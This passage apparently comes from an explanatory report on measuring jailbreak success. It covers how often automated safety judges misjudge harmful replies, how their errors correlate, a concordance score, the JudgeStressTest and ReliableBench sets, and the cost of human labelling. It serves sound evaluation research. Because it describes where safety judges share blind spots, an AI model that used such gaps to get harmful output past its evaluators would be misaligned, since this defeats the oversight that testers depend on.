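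A tester can avoid the formula by labelling whole requests. For a random sample of the requests that the judge counted as broken, a person reads the accepted replies until they find a harmful one or run out. With five accepted replies per request, a sample of 50 requests takes at most 250 labels, or about 136 if the judge's errors are independent and its precision is 31%. The tester can then estimate the share of requests with a harmful reply without assuming anything about how errors are correlated. If the search stops at its first accepted reply, there is only one reply to read per request.

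### Can more judges or easier requests replace people?

A panel of judges helps less than it seems to, because judges share many of their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with four judges while building JudgeStressTest, its set of 971 hard replies. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that the other three had all labelled wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have done about as well on these replies as on any others.

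The auditors also measured agreement. If a share $p_x$ of the judges calls reply $x$ harmful, the concordance score is

$$1 + p_x \log_2 p_x + (1 - p_x)\log_2(1 - p_x).$$

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores about 0.19. High scores did not reliably mean that the judges were right, so the auditors suggest using the score to find replies to check more closely. A tester could send most of the split votes to people, but should also include some unanimous ones to catch errors that all the judges share.

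JudgeStressTest is probably most useful for choosing a held-out judge, because a judge that does well on it is likely to have different blind spots from the four in the audit. That advantage would shrink if developers started training judges on the set.

ReliableBench takes the opposite approach and keeps only the 41 requests that judges found easiest. Even on these, average accuracy is only about 70%. If a judge misjudges 30% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, and 22% of all replies are harmful, as in the audit's full sample, only about 40% of the replies it labels harmful are harmful. The auditors also suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, so a benchmark of easy cases could leave out the kinds of harm for which a target's safeguards are least understood. ReliableBench could be a useful addition to a broader test set, but a tester who used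 it alone would still need human labels.

At one minute per reply, 250 such labels for one final result would take a little over four hours, compared with about 110 hours for the audit's 6,642. Having two people label the same replies would double the time but show how often they disagree, which matters most for partial answers. The audit's paid workers first had to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples.

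A trained labeller can tell whether the target complied with a request, which is enough to measure whether its safeguards held. But judging whether a chemical procedure would work takes a chemist, and few testers can afford to have one read every reply. They could pay an expert to read only the replies in the most dangerous categories that labellers have marked as harmful, and report only compliance for the rest.
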